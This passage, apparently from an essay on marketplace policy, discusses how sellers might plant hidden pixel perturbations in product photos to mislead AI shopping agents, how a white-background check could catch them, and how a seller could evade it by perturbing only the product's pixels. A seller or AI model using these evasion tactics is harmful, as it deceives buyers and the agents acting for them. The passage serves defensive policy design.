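The rule could also catch some hidden perturbations by accident. In pure white, every colour value is 255, so a perturbation spread across the whole photo would leave slightly grey or coloured pixels in the background. A strict automatic check could find them, but it would need to tolerate the small errors that compression introduces near the product's edges. A seller could avoid the check by changing only the product's pixels, though that would leave fewer pixels to perturb.

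A rule written for agents would be more direct. It could prohibit sellers from changing a photo to alter how software interprets it, unless people can see the change and it shows the product truthfully. This would cover the fake Rolex without banning better lighting. The marketplace would still need evidence, such as the comparison of original and blurred copies suggested earlier, because an image editor or repeated compression might also produce a noisy pattern in the pixels.
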